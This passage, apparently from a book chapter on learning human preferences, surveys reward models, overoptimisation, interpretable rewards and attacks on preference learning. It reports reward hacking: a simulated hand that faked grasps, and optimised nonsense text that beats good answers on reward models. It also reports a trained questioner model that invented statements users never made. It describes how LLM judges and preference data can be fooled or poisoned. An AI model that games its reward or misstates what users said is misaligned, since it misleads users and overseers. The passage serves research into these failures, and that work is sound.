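A designer can instead limit what the reward may depend on. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to rate each response on 13 features: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factual accuracy, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider the user's individual preferences. The model scores each feature from 1 to 10, using a separate prompt that describes both ends of the scale. For specificity, 1 means "too vague" and 10 means "very specific". A program counts the response's tokens to give a fourteenth feature.

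The researchers rescaled every feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then fitted a weight for each by logistic regression, as with driving features. They penalized large weights to reduce the regression's reliance on features that added little.

In one example, a user asks what he can create with Java. One response is a sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots".

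| Feature | Score of the sentence | Score of "Robots" | Weight | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Readability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.69 | −0.57 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Considers the context | 2.12 | −0.24 | 0.043 | 0.10 |

These five features give a reward difference of 0.93, which on its own means a 0.72 probability that a person picks the sentence.

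Go and colleagues built one version with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and another with Flan-T5-XL, an open 3-billion-parameter model from Google. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model from Flan-T5-XL on the same data, which came from Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies and from SHP, a set of replies to Reddit posts.

Their robustness test measures how much a model's scores depend on its training sample. They trained two copies of each model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, generated up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and picked the response to each prompt that copy A scored highest. If that response scored well only because of chance features of A's sample, copy B will give it a lower score. The gap between the two copies' scores was much larger for the standard model, and it grew with the number of responses to choose from. The compositional models needed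 only about 500 comparisons before their copies' scores agreed consistently.

However, this test detects only excess flexibility, since two copies of a model that rewarded nothing but length would agree almost perfectly. The researchers therefore also compared each model with a reference model trained on larger and more varied data. The compositional models' scores stayed closer to the reference model's on the responses that the reference model scored highest.

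To test for overoptimisation, the researchers treated the reference model as the true reward. They used it to label the training pairs, trained each method on those labels, and had the learned model pick the best of n responses. If learning has gone well, the true reward of the pick should rise with n along with the learned reward. The first two columns of numbers below give the rank correlation between these rewards as n increases, where 1 means that they always rise together. The last two show how often Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, preferred the learned model's pick from 16 responses to a random one. For those two columns, the researchers trained the models on the original human preferences.

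| Model | Correlation, Anthropic data | Correlation, SHP | Wins, Anthropic data | Wins, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

On SHP, searching through more responses with the standard model produced almost no consistent gain in the true reward. The GPT-3.5 version had an easier test because cost limited it to 16 responses per prompt, so comparing the two Flan-T5 models is fairer. Their win rates on SHP differ by less than the margin of error.

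It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from splitting the judgement into features. With helpfulness as its only feature, the Flan-T5 version still won 70.7% of the time on Anthropic's data, far more than the standard model and not much less than with all 14 features. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from prompting a pretrained model to rate responses instead of training it on a small dataset. Go and colleagues suspect they had too little data for the standard method. The reference model, a standard reward model trained on much more data, won 82.9% of the time, slightly more than either compositional version. So the case for using a few named features is strongest when comparisons are scarce.

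### Can a program find the features?

Fourteen features chosen by hand may leave out something that people care about. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had a program look for features in 1,000 preferred responses from each of the same two datasets. GPT-4o compared each response with five others and proposed features that set it apart. The program grouped near-duplicates, kept one from each group, and discarded any feature present in fewer than 5% of the responses. It then built up a list of 50, each time adding the feature that most helped a smaller language model to predict the text of the responses. Finally, GPT-4 scored responses on these features and a regression weighted them, as in the compositional models. These are the percentages of held-out choices that each set of features predicted:

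| Features | Anthropic data | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by hand | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1 | 67.9 |

Bravansky and colleagues conclude that their automatic features match the handmade ones on every measure and are more accurate. Their table supports this for SHP, but on Anthropic's data even 50 automatic features did slightly worse than 14 handmade ones.

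The program selects features without looking at anyone's preferences, so it can't pick one just because it fits the recorded choices. But a feature that helps to predict the text of a response, such as its topic, may have little to do with why people like it. The regression can still overfit when it has many features to weight. On SHP, two copies trained on separate samples agreed most when they used five features, and the researchers suspect that longer lists of features fitted noise.

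### When the language model ignores the answers

Questioning people with a language model fits no parameters to each person, so it can't overfit their answers as a regression can. But the model's general expectations about people can override what a particular person says. Suppose a retired reader says gardening bores her and she loves video games. The model may still assign a high probability to her liking an article about roses, because retired people often like gardening. Her answers have too little influence, as they would with a very strong prior.

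Accuracy alone won't reveal this, because general expectations are right about most people most of the time. One can check by running the same prediction prompt without any answers in it. Suppose the model predicts 78 of a reader's 100 verdicts correctly with her transcript and 75 without it, so the questions have added only three correct predictions. The 25 articles it got wrong without the transcript are worth checking separately, because they are where her verdicts differ from its general expectations. If the model with the transcript gets 7 of those 25 right and 71 of the other 75, it still misses most of what is distinctive about her, and it now gets four verdicts wrong that it had right before.

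Li and colleagues used this baseline in the GATE study. A tester can also swap two people's transcripts. If the predictions for each person hardly change, the model is making little use of what they said.

A model may also make the opposite error and give one remark too much weight, for example by rejecting every political article because the reader complained about one. *PrefDisco* describes overcorrection of this kind. Holding two separate conversations with the same person and comparing the resulting predictions would help to detect it, just as training two copies of a reward model on separate samples helps to detect overfitting.

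### What to hold out and what to retrain

Holding out comparisons at random is the weakest way to make a test set. In a set of 324 trajectories, each appears in 323 pairs, so nearly every held-out pair would contain trajectories the network had trained on. Tien and colleagues avoided this by taking their test pairs from separate trajectories. For the news reader, the same approach would mean holding out whole articles, and preferably whole weeks, in case the science articles in one week all happen to be short.

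A method meant for new users should also be tested on people whose answers were not used to train it. Otherwise it may learn the habits of its own labellers and still score well. When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT reward models on four fifths of their labellers, the models predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the choices of the remaining fifth. The drop is small, but OpenAI had screened and instructed all the labellers, so it might be larger for the general public. To test a personalised model, researchers give it each new person's answers to a fixed number of questions and measure how well it predicts that person's other choices.

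None of these tests shows what happens when software optimizes the learned reward. To find out, the tester can freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. The original policy's behavior can be misleading, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) explain in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, each round of comparisons corrects the reward for whatever the policy is currently doing, so the policy may end up behaving well even though the final reward couldn't have taught it to.

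McKinney and colleagues used simulated preferences to train a simulated running robot. They varied how much the original policy practised between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice the original policy ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward ran worse. This is probably because a well-practised robot produces mostly good clips, so the reward model gets few examples of the bad and middling movements that a beginner makes. In a simpler task, where an agent had to stay in one of two rooms, single reward networks sometimes gave mistakenly high rewards in places that the data hardly covered. Some new policies sought out those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks solved the problem in this task, although the original policies had performed equally well with one network or five.

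Some learned rewards do work when a new policy is trained on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses preferences to learn a correction to an existing reward function. New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The length of training can still matter, so the researchers advise training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used.

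A wrong reward can also pass a test by luck. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a reward network to an expert's recorded moves in a small grid world. The network's rewards differed substantially from the true ones, but policies trained on either did almost equally well because both rewards led to the same behaviour in that world. They then considered a world with an added object that destroys the goal. The learned reward would send an agent straight to the object, where it would earn a true reward of zero. The fresh policy should therefore also train in environments that differ from the one the preferences came from.

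## Which methods can be gamed?

People and programs can game all three methods, though at different points. Suppose a newspaper recommends articles according to a reader's inferred reward. A publisher could write articles that score well but that the reader wouldn't want. He could also open fake accounts and always choose his own articles, so that the newspaper learns the wrong reward. And if a language model questions the reader, it may attribute to her a taste she never expressed.

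A method can be gamed without ill will. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that a language model in training acts as an adversary of its own reward model, because training moves it towards whatever scores well.

### How much optimisation can a reward model take?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured an effect that many developers had noticed. Using people would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,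 on up to 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised responses against each small model and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways: by picking the best of n responses (best-of-n) and by training the language model with reinforcement learning. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the KL divergence, which is 0 when the responses follow the same distribution as the original model's and grows as they move away from it. For best-of-n there is a formula:

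KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

A higher α means that the true reward rises faster at first, and a higher β means that further optimisation does more damage. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Here is the best-of-n curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

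| Responses to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/2β, which here means choosing from 147 responses. Choosing from more makes the result worse, and with 24 million responses it is no better than taking the first one. This decline doesn't show in the learned reward, because adding responses can never lower the highest score.

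For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is d = 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL figure that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against learned reward.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original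 model. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that other settings might change this.

### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the learned reward can explain why high-scoring responses are worse than their scores suggest, but not why the true reward would fall as scores rise. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then truly better by only 2 points on average, because noise accounts for half of its lead. One that scores 8 points above average is truly better by 4.

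The true score can fall only if the reward model is systematically wrong about responses unlike its training data. In other experiments, for example, Gao and colleagues saw optimisation produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They attribute most of β to such systematic errors and part of the shortfall in α to noise.

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds β d ln k to the final true reward if the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, two rounds would raise the true reward from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

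The gold model was a neural network much like the reward models it was used to train. If both give a high score to the same bad answer, it counts as a success in the experiment, so the curves may understate the problem when real people are the judges. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

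### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average reward of the best of N random draws is then at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses, so however cleverly a program uses the answers, it can't do better than find the best of those 2M. A limit K on the KL divergence caps the gain separately, at σ√(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

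√(min(ln M, K))

The theoretical ceiling rises very slowly, from about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons to 5.2σ with 300,000, even if every response in the data could answer the new prompt. Under the same rule, ten times as many comparisons justify optimising harder by only 2.3 units of KL, which in best-of-n means choosing from at most about ten times as many responses.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They then chose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so that result is better evidence of slow growth than of the exact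 formula. The advantage of the square root was clearer for the larger models. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences, or by training a language model against the reward.

Lambert, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, says the usual sign of overoptimisation in training runs is that the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other tests peak and then decline. The responses often become long and confident without becoming more helpful. Some repeat rare tokens that happen to score well.

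### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for text that any reader would recognise as gibberish but that leading reward models would score highly. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score, and scrambled the language model's output before scoring so that the search could reach text unlike ordinary language. The search needed only the reward model's scores, not access to its parameters.

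Their main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led RewardBench 2. They tried two ways of scrambling and tested each with eight responses to each of 100 prompts:

| Text | Mean reward | Responses that beat the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Nonsense, first method | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Nonsense, second method | 43.78 | 100% |

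One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response was a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference of 13.12 means a person would choose the jumble about 500,000 times for every time they chose the story.

The random tokens show that the reward model doesn't give text a high score just because it is unfamiliar. Scrambling alone wasn't enough either, since before training only about 1% of the second method's responses scored higher than GPT-5's. The search had to find particular patterns, and the first method's patterns worked only when the text was long enough. Shortening the nonsense by an eighth cut its mean reward from above 30 to about 7. A second Skywork model, built on Qwen, had the same weakness, with 97.9% and 92.9% of the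 two methods' responses scoring higher than GPT-5's.

An ordinary training run is less likely to produce a model that answers in gibberish, because it keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which Zhang and colleagues removed. A developer would also notice gibberish. It would be more worrying if an optimiser found plausible text that the reward model misjudged just as badly, because a developer might not notice.

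### Training on the failures

One remedy is to find such failures first and train the reward model on them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) automate the search without a list of known weaknesses. They start with a language model trained to write responses that people prefer, and steer its choice of words towards a low reward. If the result is still a good response but scores below a bad one, they have found a failure. To find bad responses that score too high, they steer a model trained to write bad responses towards a high reward.

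The researchers did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, since earlier work suggested that these have the most influence. They added the variants that the reward model ranked wrongly to the training set, with the correct labels, and trained a new reward model on the expanded set. For Anthropic's comparisons, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

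They then padded test responses, repeated or misspelt harmful words, or put them in capitals. The new reward models lost less accuracy on average, though they did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the margin of error for tests of 512 pairs. Language models trained on the new rewards wrote less harmful responses that were about as readable as before.

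No person checked the added labels. Pathmanathan and Huang assume that the language model didn't turn good examples into bad ones, or the reverse, when it wrote the variants, and they used Gemini and GPT-4 to check this in a separate test. They don't claim that the result is robust in general, because no program can generate every possible failure.

Tamber and colleagues tested how well such training against one type of attack protects against others. The attacks included random typos and word swaps, replacements chosen to raise the score, and irrelevant sentences inserted into a response. They trained models never to score an altered text higher than the original. Training against one type of attack often gave little protection against others. Combining several types worked better, in some cases even outperforming a defence dedicated to the attack being tested. Using reward models trained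 this way to train language models also reduced reward hacking.

Tamber and colleagues allowed their attacks up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each, and report that weaker attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. They criticise an earlier defence, Adv-RM, because its developers hadn't tested it against standard attacks. Adv-RM looks for responses on which reward models disagree, but searches only readable text. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any defence against their nonsense text, and leave training on it to future work.

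### What happens to features nobody listed?

A weighted sum of ten features has fewer places where an error can go unnoticed than a network with billions of parameters. If the features are speed and distance, a jumble of programming terms won't raise the score. An attacker has to fool the measurement of a feature, for example by adding scientific vocabulary to a celebrity story. The greater danger is that optimisation will sacrifice anything the designer left out of the features to raise the score.

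Suppose a passenger cares about speed and room, but the designer listed only speed. On a crowded road the two always add up to 10, so each extra unit of speed costs a unit of room. Her true reward is ln(speed) + ln(room), which means that each further unit of either is worth less to her than the one before. On ordinary trips speed is between 2 and 5. In that range the faster drive is always better, so the program gives speed a positive weight and orders every pair correctly. Then it looks for the best drive:

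| Speed | Room | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The inferred reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises, peaks and then falls without limit as the car gets closer to the one ahead.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). As Gao and colleagues summarise it, optimising a reward that omits some of the relevant features leads, under certain conditions, to an unlimited loss of true reward, whatever the method of optimisation. The example shows why conditions are needed. Speed and room compete for a fixed total, and the harm from losing room has no limit. If adding speed didn't reduce room, the missing feature would do no damage, and if a lack of room could take at most 2 points from the passenger, the loss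 would stop there. Gao and colleagues note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found very similar curves in toy environments, so a missing feature and a neural network's blind spot can produce the same rise and fall.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others had already suggested a partial defence in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants. She presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so a candidate for the true reward is probable if it also gives that behaviour a high score. Her choice is not evidence of what she wants in situations she never considered.

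A designer might test a delivery robot only on dry pavements and give ice a weight of 0 because she never thought about it. Weights of −10 and +10 would have led to the same behaviour in her tests, so all three remain equally probable. If the robot then finds an icy short cut that saves 2 points' worth of time, the short cut is worth −8, 2 or 12 points, depending on the true weight. The average is 2, so a robot that averages over the three weights would cross the ice, while one that plans for the worst plausible case would go round.

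The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless new paving stone. It also works only if the robot can detect ice, because the robot can't be uncertain about the weight of a feature that nobody measures. A missing feature also made the passenger's car drive too close.

### Fooling a language model that judges

When a language model predicts whether the reader wants an article, a publisher can try to influence the prediction through the article's text. The evidence so far comes from language models that grade answers. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which adding a word such as "Solution", or a single colon, made a model give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. Adding phrases that suggest a consensus or changing the order of the answers can also raise scores. In one of these studies, carefully structured nonsense disrupted the grading prompt enough that trivial models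 earned high scores.

These attacks should also work on a prediction prompt, since it also asks a language model to score a text. But grading a maths answer differs from predicting one reader's taste, and the reader's transcript may limit how much a publisher can raise the score. For example, if she has said that she never reads about celebrities, a colon may not be enough to get a celebrity story a high score.

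Compositional preference models held up better than a standard reward model in an ordinary best-of-n search. But they also use a language model to score most of their features, so an attack that fools the language model on helpfulness might fool it on the other features too.

### Corrupting the answers

Random mistakes in the training answers do less harm than one might expect. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The peak gold reward still grew at about the same slow rate with more comparisons, though the fit was slightly looser. Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose errors that all favor the same outcome.

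Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 comparisons from its readers, and 100 of them are between celebrity stories and science articles. Readers chose the celebrity story in 10 of those 100, so the fitted reward for celebrity stories is 2.20 lower than for science articles. If someone reversed a third of all the answers at random, celebrity stories would win about 37 of the 100 comparisons, and their reward would still be lower. But if a publisher adds 100 false choices of celebrity stories over science articles, about 1% of the data, celebrity stories win 110 of 200 comparisons and their reward becomes 0.20 higher.

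This arithmetic applies to a hand-crafted feature for celebrity stories. A reward model might spread the damage to anything it treats as similar, or might dilute it. None of the experiments described here used deliberately misleading answers, so it is unclear which methods such answers would harm most. Questioning has an advantage when each prediction depends only on a single reader's transcript, because false accounts can't change what the system predicts for that reader.

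Software can also make honest answers unreliable by learning to look good to the people who give them. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand, trained on people's comparisons of video clips, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. People chose the clips that seemed to show a successful grasp, and the reward model learned their choices accurately.

### A questioner that puts words in people's mouths

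A model trained by reinforcement learning to question users can exploit them as well as the score. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, in one of the systems they built to compare with their method, CAPE. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ask about a person's preferences and rewarded it when the final explanation suited that person. Another language model played the user, and in this version it was cooperative and added a sentence or two to each answer.

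The trained questioner began claiming that the user had said things he hadn't. In the dialogue that Bose and colleagues publish, the user is a violin maker who wants a medical case explained at his own pace, with the symptoms grouped into patterns. The questioner asked about neither preference. It opened all five questions by falsely claiming that he had already mentioned some preference, such as hearing things repeated aloud, and then asked for details. The simulated user never objected. One of his answers described how much he knew about medical diagnosis, and the other four revealed nothing useful.

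Bose and colleagues call the pattern systematic but give no rate for it. They blame the cooperative simulated user, which accepted false premises and so hid the failure during training. They used a passive user for their main experiments, one that answers briefly and volunteers nothing. A real violin maker might have said that he had never mentioned repetition, but he might also have gone along with it out of politeness or because he assumed he had forgotten saying it.

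If nobody objects to the invented statements, they stay in the transcript. In a system like GATE, the language model could then base its predictions on an invented preference as if the user had stated it. A developer could have a program check every claim about earlier remarks against the user's actual words before sending the question. Systems that choose from a fixed set of questions, such as ratings of named criteria, cannot invent statements this way.

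### No common test

None of the studies described here subjects all three methods to the same attack, and their results aren't comparable. They include a 97.6% success rate for nonsense against a reward model, a passenger's lost room, and a single dialogue with a simulated violin maker. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to infer the same people's preferences with each one, give an optimiser the same budget to search for high-scoring options, and then ask those people whether they wanted the options it found. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with a fixed share of false answers in the training data, and with questioners that real people could contradict.

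## Can a person read and correct what was inferred?

Suppose a newspaper keeps recommending celebrity stories to a reader who doesn't want them. To correct this, she would need to see what her inferred reward depends on, predict the reward it gives to articles she hasn't seen, and change it knowing what effect the change will have. People call all three interpretability, but a method can provide one without the others. A label such as "recommended because you read about space" shows her something the reward depends on, but doesn't let her predict next week's recommendations or change the reward.

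A short list of weights seems to let a reader see what counts, add up the reward of any article, and predict the effect of a correction. If science is worth +2 and politics −1, she can set politics to 0 knowing that only the rewards of political articles will change. The weights may still misrepresent what she cares about.

### When two features overlap

Suppose the newspaper's list includes one feature for science and another for quoting a researcher. The reader values science at +2 and is indifferent to quotations. But in the pairs she has compared, every science article quotes a researcher and no other article does. Her choices then determine only the sum of the two weights:

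| Weights (science, quotation) | Science with a quotation | Science without one | Quotation without science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, −3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

All four rows fit her choices equally well, because the last two columns describe articles she has never compared. Many programs penalise the sum of the squared weights. That sum is smallest for (1, 1), so these programs would report that she likes quotations as much as science.

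She reads this, knows it is wrong, and sets the weight for quotations to 0. The reward of an ordinary science article falls from 2 to 1, and the predicted probability that she picks it over a gardening article falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Her correction was right, but it made the predictions worse. To prevent this, the program has to refit the science weight while holding the quotation weight at 0, which brings the reward back to 2.

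When two features usually appear together, a few comparisons that separate them still leave each feature's weight uncertain. Suppose a reader compares 200 articles with a gardening article. Of the 200, 190 are about science and have a quotation, 5 are about science but have no quotation, and 5 have a quotation but aren't about science. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate, is about 0.22 for the sum of the two weights but about 0.76 for each weight alone. A list of best-fitting weights leaves out this uncertainty, which a posterior would show.

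The weights inferred for one person can be too noisy to be worth reading. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how much features such as refusals, coherence and lists affected each participant's judgements of AI responses, separately from two random halves of that participant's conversations. The two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.02. According to the study's estimates for the whole group, people did differ in stable ways, but each person supplied too little data to show how. The reasons participants gave for their judgements were far more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the halves.

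### Letting people edit the inferences

When a person's choices aren't enough to determine the weights, that person may be able to help. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and comes earlier in the alphabet. Anyone would guess that class size mattered, but a Bradley-Terry model treats both differences as equally plausible explanations.

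In their method, a language model writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten named dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, action intensity and humour. The program then finds a direction for each dimension in the 4,096 numbers that a neural network computes from an option's description, so it can score any option on all ten.

Participants made 20 choices between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. After each choice, some of them saw three inferences about their tastes, which they could confirm or remove. Others could move each inference along a scale from "skip" to "love". The program averaged this feedback into a stated weight s for each dimension and chose the weights w that minimised

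−ln(likelihood of the choices) + (λ/2) Σ wₖ² + (μ/2) Σ (wₖ − sₖ)²

The last term pulls each weight towards what the person said, and μ sets the strength of the pull. An edit therefore adds evidence without overruling the person's choices, so removing an inference may not set its weight to zero.

Separate groups of about 150 people tested each step. The figures are changes in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points:

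| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding "confirm or remove" | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The feedback helped most when the program had seen few choices. Confirming and removing inferences about films didn't help (the −0.7 is within the margin of error), yet participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes to the ones based on choices alone, and rated the predictions as more accurate. So a person's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it predicts what she will choose.

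### Rewards in the form of a tree

A reward tree can express rules that a weighted sum can't, such as "distance doesn't matter once the aircraft is too low", and a person can still follow it by hand. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, devised an algorithm that learns a reward tree from comparisons. The tree puts each moment of a trajectory through a series of yes-or-no tests on named features, such as whether the car is within 5 metres of the one ahead. Each route through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds a reward.

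Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined the algorithm, which now works in four stages:

1. The program fits a Bradley-Terry model that gives each whole trajectory a score, without looking at its features.
2. It spreads each score evenly over the trajectory's moments, and sets the reward of a leaf to the average over all the moments that end up there.
3. Starting from a single leaf, it tries every feature and threshold, and makes the split that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. It repeats this until no split helps or the tree reaches a size limit.
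4. It removes the tests again one at a time, and keeps the version with the best balance of few errors and few leaves.

Suppose drive A scores 10 and drive B scores 0, and each lasts ten moments, so each moment counts as 1 in A and 0 in B. A spends 8 moments at a safe distance and 2 too close, and B does the reverse. The leaf for a safe distance gets the average, (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8, and the leaf for too close gets 0.2. Adding up the leaf values for each drive's moments gives A 6.8 and B 3.2, so the tree ranks them correctly.

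Spreading the score evenly also rewards anything that accompanies good behaviour. In one of Bewley and Lecue's tests, 62 people compared recordings of a simulated car that had to reach a goal. The car trained on the resulting tree sometimes reached the goal and sometimes just drove straight ahead. The reason was visible in the tree, which gave the highest reward for being near the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. In the recordings, the car always started facing right, so most successes came when the goal was on the right and the car could drive straight to it. In one late episode, the car drove ahead for all 200 moments with the goal behind it and still earned a learned reward in its top 10%.

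Nobody could have diagnosed this so directly from a neural network's parameters. But the researchers also needed to know how the car started, and they suggest better-balanced recordings rather than an edit to the tree. Reading a reward also has limits, since the car never learned to put the goal first even though the goal had the highest reward in the tree.

### What a tree costs in performance

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 comparisons for each. A program that knew the true reward supplied the answers. The table shows how much worse the aircraft flew with the learned reward than with the true one, where 0 means no loss and 1 means that it flew no better than at random:

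| Task | Network | Refined tree | Tree with the original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative value means the aircraft flew slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. The original rule splits a leaf so that the scores within each part are as similar as possible. This is faster to compute but only loosely related to predicting comparisons correctly. Trees lost the most performance in formation flying, where the true reward was a simple weighted sum. On two of the tasks, the refined trees predicted the comparisons better than the networks did, but the aircraft still flew worse with the trees.

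Trees held up well with poor data. Neither trees nor networks did much worse with a quarter of the data, and both tolerated wrong answers in up to about 20% of comparisons. The researchers also simulated a forgetful judge who gave more weight to the end of each flight. Networks usually stayed ahead, but their lead tended to shrink as conditions got worse. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) reports the same pattern. The flying tests included no real people, whose mistakes are harder to handle than those of a simulated judge.

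The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It had learned that flying below an altitude of 50 is bad, but not that the ideal distance from the other aircraft is 20, because none of its tests used a distance threshold below 43.3. It also tested features that the true reward ignores. The researchers could trace the low reward for low flying to 30 moments in four trajectories. In all 49 comparisons between a trajectory that included such moments and one that entered the neighbouring leaf, the simulated judge had preferred the one that stayed high. If a leaf looks wrong, a designer can find the answers that produced it and ask those questions again.

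### Readable features inside a reward model

Trees need named features, but a reward model for text has only the unnamed numbers in its list h. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses h as a combination of more readable features, drawn from a much longer list. It is trained to reconstruct h from these features as closely as possible. Only a few features may be active for any one text, which pushes each feature towards a recognisable theme. A language model then reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it.

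Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text, attached it halfway up a Llama model, and discarded the layers above. The reward is again a weighted sum:

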